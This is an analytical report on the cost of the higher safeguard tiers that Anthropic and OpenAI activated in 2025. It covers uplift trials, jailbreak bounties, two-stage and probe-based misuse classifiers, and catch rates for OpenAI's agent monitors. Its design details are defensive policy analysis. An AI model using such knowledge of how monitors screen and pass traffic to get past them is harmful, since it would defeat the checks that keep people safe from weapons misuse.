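# What higher safeguard tiers cost frontier AI developers in 2025

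## Which safeguard tiers were activated in 2025, and what counts as a cost?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them publish a safety framework, a policy under which models with more dangerous capabilities get stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, first applied the higher safeguard tiers of their frameworks in 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a tier it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards it reserves for models of High biological and chemical capability. Neither company had established that its model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, and both described the step as a precaution.

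Safety frameworks are largely companies' promises about their own conduct, so their worth depends on what a company will give up to keep them. The 2025 activations were early cases in which outsiders could see some of what companies gave up.

### How a framework sets off a higher tier

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version effective 14 May 2025, defines a capability threshold as a preset level of ability at which the existing safeguards would leave a meaningfully higher risk and the company must adopt stronger ones. The stronger safeguards must meet a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse of the model through Anthropic's own products, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the model weights. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and a thief who has them can run it without safeguards. The baseline tier, ASL-2, already included training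 the model to refuse dangerous requests and defences against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to counter persistent misuse and more capable attackers, but not states that target the company specifically.

The burden of proof matters more here than the definition. Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed a threshold, and move up a tier, unless it can make the case that the model is safely below it. Making that case means mapping the ways an attacker could use the model, testing versions without safety training, and forecasting how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. Uncertainty is therefore enough to trigger the higher tier, and a footnote in the policy covers the possibility of a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk.

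OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April of that year, tracks three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Both refer to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with High biological capability needs adequate safeguards against misuse before outside users get it. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them. Every OpenAI activation in 2025 discussed here was at High, the less demanding threshold.

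Only insiders decide which safeguards to apply at Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

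### Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

Anthropic calls this threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in a technical subject. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with the model, words the threshold a little more loosely, as help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying the weapons, so a model could meet this version without meeting the policy's.

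Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released at ASL-2 and was sufficiently far below the threshold for stronger protections, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work. After that launch, Anthropic decided to build the stronger protections for its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It said it wanted the protections working before it needed them, and that it expected to get them partly wrong at first and wanted to start correcting them early.

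In a controlled trial that Anthropic (2025) reported on its Transparency Hub, a site that summarises its safety testing, participants worked on planning and acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only basic internet resources scored 25% (± 13 points). Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same release as Opus 4, scored 42% (± 11), and those with Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13). Both models ran without their safeguards. Opus 4 thus multiplied the score by about 2.5 and Sonnet 4 by about 1.7.

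This evidence is suggestive but loose. The range for Opus 4 doesn't overlap the control group's, but it slightly overlaps the range for Sonnet 4, which ended up in a different tier. A good score on a written plan also doesn't show that someone could build a weapon. But the trial was only one input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models also reports that Opus 4 did better on virus acquisition tasks and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it, and that several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic was also cautious in compiling the evidence, using the scores that any snapshot of the model had reached during training, not just the final version.

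When Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3, it was still evaluating whether ASL-2 would have been enough. The company explained that tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to interpret, and that interpreting them takes longer as a model gets closer to the capability threshold. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next tier up, and it kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because that model's gains were more modest. Anthropic called the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action" and reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further testing put the model below the threshold.

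By launch day, Anthropic had little discretion over whether to activate the higher safeguard tier for Opus 4. Its policy requires the higher tier whenever the company cannot show that a model is safely below the threshold, and Anthropic said it could not show this for Opus 4. The alternatives were to hold the model back for more testing or break the policy. Anthropic presented the activation as proactive, which the policy also allows. It had more freedom to choose months earlier, when it started building the safeguards.

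The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers as they pass and can block them. Anthropic defined prohibited uses, permissible uses close to them, and plainly harmless uses, then trained the classifiers on artificial examples it generated of each. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, and the company put their computing cost at no more than "moderate". They were aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past all of a system's defences, because an attacker would need help over many sessions and would gain little from a single leaked fact. Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower monitoring of past traffic, payments to researchers who report jailbreaks, and a process for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks of a new attack. Vetted organisations could get exemptions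 from some of the blocking.

The security side involved more than 100 new controls. Anyone who wants access to the weights must give a reason, use a physical key and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Staff computers run only approved software. The least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so a thief would need a lot of time or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside the 5–10% it expected in its policy. Anthropic also noted on its policy page that the version that took effect eight days before the launch widened the category of insiders whom the standard does not cover.

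### ChatGPT agent as High capability

ChatGPT agent can use a visual web browser, run code and do multi-step research. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI compares this assistance with the tools available in 2021, so help that a novice could already have found online by then does not count.

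OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model met this test. OpenAI acted anyway, arguing that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High and that each new one added a little capability, so several small increases could cross the threshold even if no single increase appeared to. This is a sensible worry about any threshold that a company checks one release at a time, and it applies even if the agent was not much more dangerous than its predecessor.

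SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent without its safeguards, found it roughly level with o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, on tasks that did not require gathering and comparing many sources. It did better where such searching helped. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It also partly succeeded in a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by getting around an established control. But it scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates on a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols.

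Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with the unprotected model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and saw substantial potential for it to help, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They were more doubtful that it would help beginners. The agent still got details wrong, and those errors could cause even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

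OpenAI also ran a trial with novices. People without a biology background took quizzes on producing abrin, a plant toxin, and anthrax, once with ordinary search tools and once with the agent as well. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but a smaller one remains possible. Participants used a pre-release version of the product, whereas Anthropic had removed the safeguards from its models before its trial. OpenAI's result is therefore evidence that the protected product gave novices little help, but much weaker evidence about what the model could do without safeguards, which is what the threshold concerns.

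*OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who conceded that nobody could say for sure whether the model would enable a novice. He still thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's in outline. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. It also added two layers of automated screening. A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic for biological content and sends whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI tuned both layers to catch as much dangerous material as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless use. It added account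 bans, with referral to the police in extreme cases, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. It was also building a trusted access programme to give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences detailed answers on sensitive biology, but no help with weapons.

OpenAI also added safeguards that went beyond the threshold before launch, after experts it consulted warned that the agent might help people who are already skilled. Its listed security measures were access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring, but it gave no number of controls or share of staff to compare with Anthropic's.

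### The other cases of 2025

Three weeks later OpenAI extended the High designation to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the justification for the agent almost word for word, but the capability evidence for a change of tier was even weaker than it had been for the agent. SecureBio found the model slightly better than o3 on some tests and slightly worse on others, and OpenAI had released o3 without the designation. OpenAI had already built the safeguards and used them on one product, so extending them to another cost less.

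Anthropic also kept ASL-3 for later models. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* covers an update to Opus 4 and includes a new round of tests for ruling out ASL-4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower and more thorough version of its Gemini model, had reached an early-warning level for CBRN. Google sets this level below the actual threshold so that it has time to respond.

| Date in 2025 | Developer | Model | Tier or finding | Precautionary? |
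|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Yes; threshold not ruled out |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Stayed at ASL-2 | No activation |
| 17 July | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High, biological and chemical | Yes; no definitive evidence |
| 1 August | Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early-warning level for CBRN | Warning stage, short of the threshold |
| 5 August | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | Continued from Opus 4 |
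| 7 August | OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking | High, biological and chemical | Yes; no definitive evidence |
| 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | Continued; first Sonnet model in the tier |
| 24 November | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 | Continued |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a useful comparison on capability. SecureBio's tests for the GPT-5 release also included xAI's Grok 4, which scored 51.7% on practical molecular biology, against 48.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 49.2% for o3. It did worse on the hardest biology questions, with 37.4% against 47.6% for gpt-5-thinking. On this evidence a model from a third developer was in roughly the same range as one that OpenAI had chosen to treat as High. Scores do not move a model into a tier by themselves, though. The developer's own framework and judgment do that.

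### What counts as a cost

The cost of a tier is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the tier. Many of the most readily available figures don't measure this difference. For example, 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security, but a company with valuable secrets and large corporate customers would employ security staff anyway. Only the staff beyond that baseline count as a cost of ASL-3, and nobody outside the company knows how many there were. Anthropic itself described many of the new controls as standard practice at other security-conscious firms. It would presumably have adopted some of them eventually, so the tier's cost for those controls is the expense of adopting them early.

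Costs are also hard to match to activation dates. Anthropic started preparing after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI described its safeguards as building on more than a year of work in biology and chemistry. Spending on this preparation is a cost of the tier even though it came well before activation. But a developer can reuse one model's classifiers for the next, so assigning the full development cost to Opus 4 or to ChatGPT agent would overstate what either release cost.

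Safeguards have both one-off and running costs. Designing the classifiers and installing the security controls are mostly one-off costs. Screening every conversation and keeping people on hand to review suspicious accounts cost money for as long as the model is in use. If Anthropic had used its right to withdraw ASL-3 from Opus 4, it would have ended some of the running costs without recovering any of the money already spent.

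A safeguard's cost to the developer also differs from its burden on users. OpenAI's category of high-risk biology includes work that could serve vaccines and therapies, and a vaccine researcher who gets only a general answer loses time. OpenAI loses revenue only if she cancels her subscription, buys less, or puts other customers off. A safeguard can therefore cost the company little while seriously delaying a small group of scientists, and the company's accounts would not show that delay.

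For the developer's side, a simple sum will do:

C = F + (h × I) + S + (D × P) − G

C is the net cost over some period, such as the first year. F is fixed spending on building the safeguards, including staff salaries. The compute overhead h is the extra computing the safeguards need, as a share of what it takes to run the model alone, and I is what the developer spends on running the models the tier covers. S is sales lost because the safeguards blocked something a customer wanted. Strictly, S should be lost profit, since a customer who leaves also stops using computing the developer pays for. D is the number of days the tier delayed the release, and P is the daily profit at stake. G is the commercial gain from being trusted, such as a contract with a bank or government agency that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

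Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a developer spends $20 million building the safeguards and $200 million a year running the model, and that the safeguards add 5% to the running cost. The developer loses $3 million in sales but wins $10 million in business because customers trust it. It also releases the model a week late and loses $1 million in profit for each day of delay. The net cost is 20 + 10 + 3 + 7 − 10, or $30 million. A ten-week delay would raise the net cost to $93 million. If the delay were still one week but trust brought in $40 million, the net cost would be zero.

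The terms affect one another. A developer that starts early spends more on F before it knows whether it needs the safeguards, but it keeps D small. Anthropic's policy also limits D by allowing interim measures if the full ASL-3 measures are not ready. The interim measures must give the same level of assurance, and may include blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for a particular subject. Among the options that are safe enough, Anthropic commits to picking the one that changes the customer's experience least. Using interim measures moves part of the possible cost from delay to S, where it is harder to see.

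P is easy to overstate, because a customer who waits a week and then subscribes costs the developer only a week's fees. Only a customer who goes to a competitor and stays there costs more. I is also easy to overstate, because it should cover only the models in the tier. In May 2025 that meant Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4. Once Anthropic put Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 in September, the same percentage overhead applied to a larger base.

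## Did activation delay any release?

When they announced their higher safeguard tiers, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said the safeguards had delayed a launch. Both companies started preparing early enough that a long delay is unlikely, but either could have delayed a launch by days or a few weeks without any public sign of it.

### Anthropic, February to May

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025 and Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. It decided to build the ASL-3 protections after the February launch, so it had less than three months to prepare a set of classifiers and more than 100 security controls. That is a short time, but Anthropic had earlier work to build on. Its researchers had already published the classifier method, and it had run a jailbreak bounty programme in 2024. When it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also anticipated that it might use the higher tier for its next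 model.

Much of the testing could go ahead before Opus 4 was finished. Anthropic used the classifiers to guard Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, through the security company HackerOne, paid outside researchers to get past them. By launch day, researchers in the bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak, according to Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic patched the jailbreak and paid the finder $25,000. Shortly before launch, Anthropic also tested near-final versions of the system with its own teams and outside partners.

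Earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finalising the safeguards, its chief scientist Jared Kaplan told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers," and said the company was trying to be "proactively prepared". Perrigo reports Anthropic's argument that its policy gives it a commercial reason to build safeguards in time, since it could lose customers if it had to hold back a new model. Kaplan's remarks are good evidence that the company wanted to avoid a delay, but weaker evidence that it succeeded, because a company still finishing its safeguards in the month of the launch can't have had much time to spare.

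A developer that is short of time may release on schedule with weaker safeguards instead of delaying. At launch, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and expected them to become tight enough to make theft very difficult only over time. Its classifiers covered only biological weapons, and it had narrowed its security standard eight days earlier. This is roughly consistent with safeguards that had to fit a fixed launch date, but also with a plan to start with a rough version and improve it, which is how Anthropic described its approach.

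Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, which is slight evidence against a long delay. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2, so Anthropic could have released it earlier if only the ASL-3 work was holding up Opus 4. But Anthropic may have wanted one launch for the whole Claude 4 family, in which case a delay to Opus 4 would have held back Sonnet 4 too and cost Anthropic more.

Having the safeguards ready may have allowed Opus 4 to launch earlier. Without them, a company with the same policy would have had to finish evaluating the model before launch or find interim measures. But a developer with no such policy could have launched as soon as the model was ready.

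In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky recalled that the ASL-3 classifiers took a good deal of effort to get working, and then more to make cheap and practical. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he isn't an independent witness. He also credited Anthropic's safety policy with getting people assigned to safeguards. Soon after the company adopted it, the security team reported that it could not comply without more staff, and it got them. Karnofsky doubted that a fast-moving company with "a zillion priorities" would otherwise have done everything that ASL-3 required.

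He described costs in staff and attention, without mentioning a later launch date. He also thought such policies work best when their targets are hard but achievable, and less well when the only way to comply is to pause.

### OpenAI, June to August

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI publicly warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3 to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), but OpenAI gave no date. It launched ChatGPT agent 29 days after the warning.

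Four weeks would have been very little time to build the safeguards, but OpenAI already had early versions running. It had applied its whole plan, from automated monitors to human review, to many of its current models, including o3, which it judged to be below High. It used this experience to improve the monitors and fix problems in how its human reviewers worked. OpenAI therefore incurred some of the cost of the High tier on models outside it.

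In a footnote to the June post, OpenAI acknowledged that its framework could mean delaying a release, limiting who can use a model or turning off features, "even if it disappoints users". OpenAI didn't mention a delay in that post or in the agent's release notes, but a company would be unlikely to disclose a missed internal date in either.

Some customers had to wait for the agent after 17 July. OpenAI planned to give it to Pro subscribers that day, to Plus and Team subscribers over the next few days, and to Enterprise and Education customers in the following weeks, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025). The Plus and Team rollout took longer than planned, and OpenAI apologised for the delay when it finished on 24 July. Pro subscribers had used the agent so heavily that OpenAI had to delay access for the others, according to BGR's *New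 ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* (2025).

The official record contains no mention of a delay caused by activation. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), list 17 July as the release date for Pro, Plus and Team. They list 8 August for Enterprise and Education, which fits the original plan.

Reports conflict on when the agent became available in Europe. The Decoder reported that at launch OpenAI was still preparing access for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, but gave no cause. A week later, the BGR writer reported that the agent was available in Europe and that he had already tried it. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Finally Rolling Out ChatGPT Agent for Eligible Users After Week-Long Delay* (2025) says it was still unavailable there after 24 July and attributes the delay to "compliance and infrastructure updates", without citing a source. The BGR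 account is better evidence on availability because it is first-hand, though one user's access doesn't prove that everyone in the region had it.

The cause of the wait in Europe is not established, because none of these reports gives OpenAI's own explanation. The biological safeguards are an unlikely cause, since OpenAI had already judged them good enough for customers elsewhere and a classifier that screens conversations about pathogens in other regions can also do so in Europe. BGR also treated a late arrival in Europe as normal for new AI features, which suggests a cause unrelated to the High designation. The wait should not be attributed to the tier without evidence linking the two.

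### Why outsiders can't see a delay

To measure a delay, one needs to know when the company would have launched without the safeguards. Let m be the day when the model and everything else needed for the launch are ready, and s the day when the safeguards are ready. A company that won't launch without the safeguards has to wait for the later of the two, so the delay in days is

D = max(0, s − m)

The public knows only when Opus 4 launched, so it can't tell whether the higher tier delayed the release. For example, if the model was ready on 1 May and its safeguards on 22 May, the tier delayed Anthropic's release by three weeks. The launch date would have been the same if the safeguards had been ready on 1 May and the model on 22 May, but the tier would have caused no delay.

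Anthropic's internal schedule would help, but it might not settle whether activation delayed a release. If the planners allowed time for the safeguards from the start, the schedule would show no missed date, even if they would have chosen an earlier release date without the tier. Work on the safeguards can also delay the rest of the product, because engineers who spend April connecting classifiers to it have less time for other product work.

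The date s also depends partly on judgment. Heidecke told Axios that 99% accuracy would not be enough for detecting biological misuse and that OpenAI needed something like "near perfection", with human monitoring to catch whatever got through. No company can wait for perfection, so someone has to decide when the safeguards are good enough, and that person usually knows the planned launch date.

### The open-weight model

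OpenAI did postpone a model for safety testing that summer. The model was open-weight, so anyone would be able to download the weights and run it on their own machines. On 11 July, six days before the agent's launch, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the model would not come out the following week as planned, and he gave no new date (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

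Altman said OpenAI delayed the release to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", which he did not name. In a post that Gizmodo (2025) quotes, he added that nobody can pull weights back after their release. Safety testing may not explain the whole delay, since Phillips notes in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* that Altman had made a similar announcement a month earlier.

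OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. It reported that even a version its staff had deliberately trained to be more dangerous did not reach High capability. OpenAI therefore never activated the higher tier for this model, so activation did not cause the delay. If Altman's explanation is right, OpenAI used the three weeks to check the model.

Checking whether a model reaches High matters more for an open-weight model than for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI can screen the agent's conversations, ban its users and retrain its classifiers after a new attack, but it can do none of this when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. A finding of High would therefore have been a much bigger obstacle to releasing the open-weight model, and OpenAI had good reason to be sure of the result before it published the weights.

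The delay also cost OpenAI fairly little money because it was giving the model away, though it gave Chinese developers such as DeepSeek more time to strengthen their lead in open models. Still, the episode suggests that OpenAI would postpone an announced release for safety testing. The agent's launch was a surprise, with no date announced beforehand, so OpenAI could have delayed it by two weeks in July without having to explain why to the public.

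### How early preparation hides the cost

Early preparation swaps a possible delay, which customers would notice, for earlier spending, which they would not.

The hypothetical developer from before would spend $20 million on safeguards and earn $1 million in profit a day from its launch. If the safeguards take 12 weeks to build and the model will be ready in 12 weeks, the developer can launch on time by starting the safeguards now. If it instead waits for the results of its dangerous-capability tests in week 10, and they show that it needs the safeguards, it finishes them in week 22, launches ten weeks late and loses $70 million in profit. If the tests show that the model is safe without the safeguards, waiting saves the developer $20 million.

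Which choice is cheaper depends on q, the probability that the model will need the safeguards. Using F for the cost of building them and P for the daily profit at stake, early preparation is cheaper on average when

F < q × (F + D × P)

Here that means 20 < q × 90, so the developer should start early if it thinks q is above about 22%. The actual threshold would be lower, because the developer can reuse the safeguards for its next model.

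OpenAI said in June that it expected its upcoming models to reach High, which implies a probability well above 22%. At that probability, a company that meant to follow its own framework would have started early even if it cared only about profit.

Preparing safeguards early replaces a delay with spending that outsiders can't easily see. At Anthropic, this included bounties for attacks on classifiers protecting a model that didn't need them, and staff time that could have gone to other work. At OpenAI, it included running monitors and human review on o3. Neither company published a total for this early work, and none of it would appear in a comparison of launch dates.

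## What did the safeguards cost to build and run?

Anthropic has disclosed more about the computing its classifiers use than about any other cost of its higher tier. A research version from January 2025 added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model. By the end of the year, Anthropic was testing a version that probably added about 1%. The costs of testing, staff and security are harder to estimate, partly because companies as valuable as Anthropic and OpenAI would have paid for a lot of security anyway.

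### How a classifier adds to the computing bill

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time, and writing a token costs more than reading one. Anthropic's classifiers are also language models, so each one adds to the number of tokens read in every exchange.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the design that Anthropic later used for ASL-3. One classifier checks the prompt and outputs its result as a single token. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, outputs only a score for each token, and can stop the answer partway.

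To estimate the cost, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and priced the tokens at Anthropic's rates for outside developers. Prompts averaged about 19,323 tokens and answers only 607, presumably because a prompt also includes the earlier conversation and any documents the user attached. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and they guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

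Let N be the number of tokens in the prompt and M the number in the answer. If the guarded model costs r for each token it reads and w for each token it writes, and a classifier costs c for each token it reads, the compute overhead is

h = c × (N + M) / (r × N + w × M)

This leaves out the one-token verdict, which makes almost no difference. The researchers didn't publish the prices they used, but prices per million tokens of $3 for reading (r), $15 for writing (w) and $0.80 for the classifiers (c) come very close to their result. At those prices, the guarded model costs 5.8 cents to read the average prompt and 0.9 cents to write the answer, or 6.7 cents. The classifiers add about 1.6 cents. That makes the overhead (h) 23.8%, compared with the 23.7% the researchers reported.

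About 97% of the classifiers' cost comes from reading prompts, so the overhead depends heavily on how people use the model. At the same prices, the overhead is only 9% for a customer who sends 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Classifier size matters even more. If Anthropic had used Sonnet itself for both classifiers, the overhead would have been about 89%. If those classifiers had also written out their reasoning before each verdict, they would have cost as much as the model they were guarding.

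The 23.7% is an estimate based on list prices, which include profit, so the true ratio of costs is different if Anthropic earns a bigger margin on one model than on the other. Sharma and colleagues also assumed an efficient set-up in which the classifiers don't have to reprocess their standing instructions each time. For simplicity, they estimated the cost of checking finished answers, although a live product has to check an answer while the model is still writing it.

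At the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic called the overhead "moderate". Sharma and colleagues also used that word for 23.7%, so a reader could reasonably take it to mean about a quarter. The figure for Opus 4 was probably lower, because the production classifiers were smaller than earlier ones and Opus 4 was a bigger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A classifier processes the same text whichever model it protects, so it adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. If Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the research classifiers would have added a little under 5%.

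### How the overhead fell

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic had greatly reduced the compute needed to run the classifiers. It was blunter than the earlier paper, which had called the original system's overhead "moderate", and said that the 23% overhead had limited how practical the system was to deploy. Several people worked on both papers, and each team was recommending a new design, so "moderate" and "limiting" may well describe the same overhead.

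Anthropic first replaced its separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the prompt that led to it. This was harder to get around, but checking the answers now took a model the size of Haiku instead of a smaller one. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more than the previous generation.

Anthropic then split the work into two stages. A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about 10%, to a better classifier that costs about three times as much per exchange. If the better classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the two stages together cost 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that. The two-stage system, which also used newer underlying models and more efficient software, cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. The newer second-stage classifier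 alone would have cut the cost to a third, so splitting the work accounted for the smaller part of the saving.

By then the first stage accounted for most of the spending, and the final version cut that cost to almost nothing by using a linear probe. As a model writes, it produces a large set of internal numbers for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. This takes little extra computation because the guarded model has already produced the numbers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the researchers estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

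In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full classifier. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is about 0.055 units, compared with 0.43 for the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues report this as an eightfold reduction. The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier.

All these costs are relative to the previous generation. The table below converts them into rough overheads, assuming that the previous generation added 23.7%, as in the original research. The last column shows what each overhead would cost the hypothetical developer from earlier, which spends $200 million a year running its model. The figures in the two right-hand columns are calculated from these assumptions, and Anthropic has not published them.

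| System | Cost relative to previous generation | Rough compute overhead | Yearly cost to the hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 23.7% | $47 million |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% | $71 million |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 6.6% | $13 million |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.8% | $1.7 million |

The relative costs are more reliable than the percentages. The previous generation in the 2026 comparison used a smaller answer classifier than the system behind the 23.7%, and the four systems did not all guard the same model. The two papers also can't have measured cost in the same way. Under the original token count, using a bigger model to read the answers would have raised the cost by 3% at most, because answers are a small part of the text, yet the exchange classifier cost 50% more. Checking an answer a few tokens at a time may cost more per token than reading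 a prompt in one go, or the later traffic may have had longer answers. But even if the true starting point were twice 23.7%, the final system would add less than 2%.

The saving came too late to lower Anthropic's costs in 2025. The company tested the final system that December in a shadow deployment, running it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see what it would have flagged. For the seven months before that, Anthropic must have been paying for a more expensive system.

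The engineering also cost money. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and credits about half of them with work on infrastructure or monitoring. For the hypothetical developer, moving from the previous generation to the final system would save about $46 million a year, enough to pay about 90 engineers at an assumed $500,000 each. The work is clearly worthwhile for a developer with that much traffic, but one with a hundredth of the traffic would save less than one engineer's salary and would do better to copy the published method.

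### What Anthropic's chief executive said about the cost

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most direct figure for the cost of deployed classifiers in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that in some models they are "close to 5% of total inference costs", meaning the costs of running the models rather than training them, and that this cuts into the company's margins.

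Amodei's 5% is a share of the total cost, including the classifiers, so it equals an overhead of about 5.3% (5/95) on the model alone. The 23.7% in the original research is an overhead on the model alone, which equals about 19% of the total. Amodei's figure is therefore roughly a quarter of what Anthropic's researchers had estimated a year before.

Amodei's 5% share is much too high for the final system, at least on a model like Sonnet. It would fit the two-stage system guarding a model of that size, or the original classifiers guarding a model about five times as expensive. Amodei doesn't say which models he means. His wording suggests that the share is smaller for others, and models outside ASL-3 didn't need these classifiers, so the average across all of Anthropic's models was probably well below 5%.

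If a company spends 40 cents of every dollar of revenue on running its models, and classifiers account for 5% of that spending, the classifiers cost it 2 cents per dollar of revenue. This is a noticeable expense, but the company could cover it with a small price rise or a modest improvement in efficiency.

Amodei has reasons to make the cost sound significant. In the same passage, he warns that competitors could save money by dropping their classifiers and argues that the government may eventually have to step in, and both points are stronger if the saving is large. But he knows the company's accounts, and "close to 5%" is a modest number for someone who wants to stress a burden. His figure is better evidence about production costs than any conversion from the research papers.

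The figure probably leaves out some related computing, because Amodei was writing about the classifiers that block answers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company also runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations to look for jailbreaks that got through. These can use more computing per conversation because nobody is waiting for an answer, and Anthropic may count that computing elsewhere.

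### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI's two monitors for ChatGPT agent, the fast classifier and the slower reasoning model, work on the same principle as Anthropic's two-stage system, but they have more to check than they would for a chatbot. According to OpenAI, the system scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer at several points in each turn of a conversation. A single research request might involve dozens of tool calls. But the agent's own work on such a request is also expensive, so the monitors need not account for a larger share of the total cost than they would for a chatbot.

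If the fast classifier costs a per exchange, the reasoning model costs b, and the classifier passes on a share e, the monitoring costs

a + e × b

The reasoning model writes out its thinking before it decides, so b is probably large, and the total depends mostly on e. OpenAI tuned the fast classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content. In tests it caught 96%, but about 26% of what it flagged was unrelated to biology, so OpenAI was paying for many unnecessary second checks.

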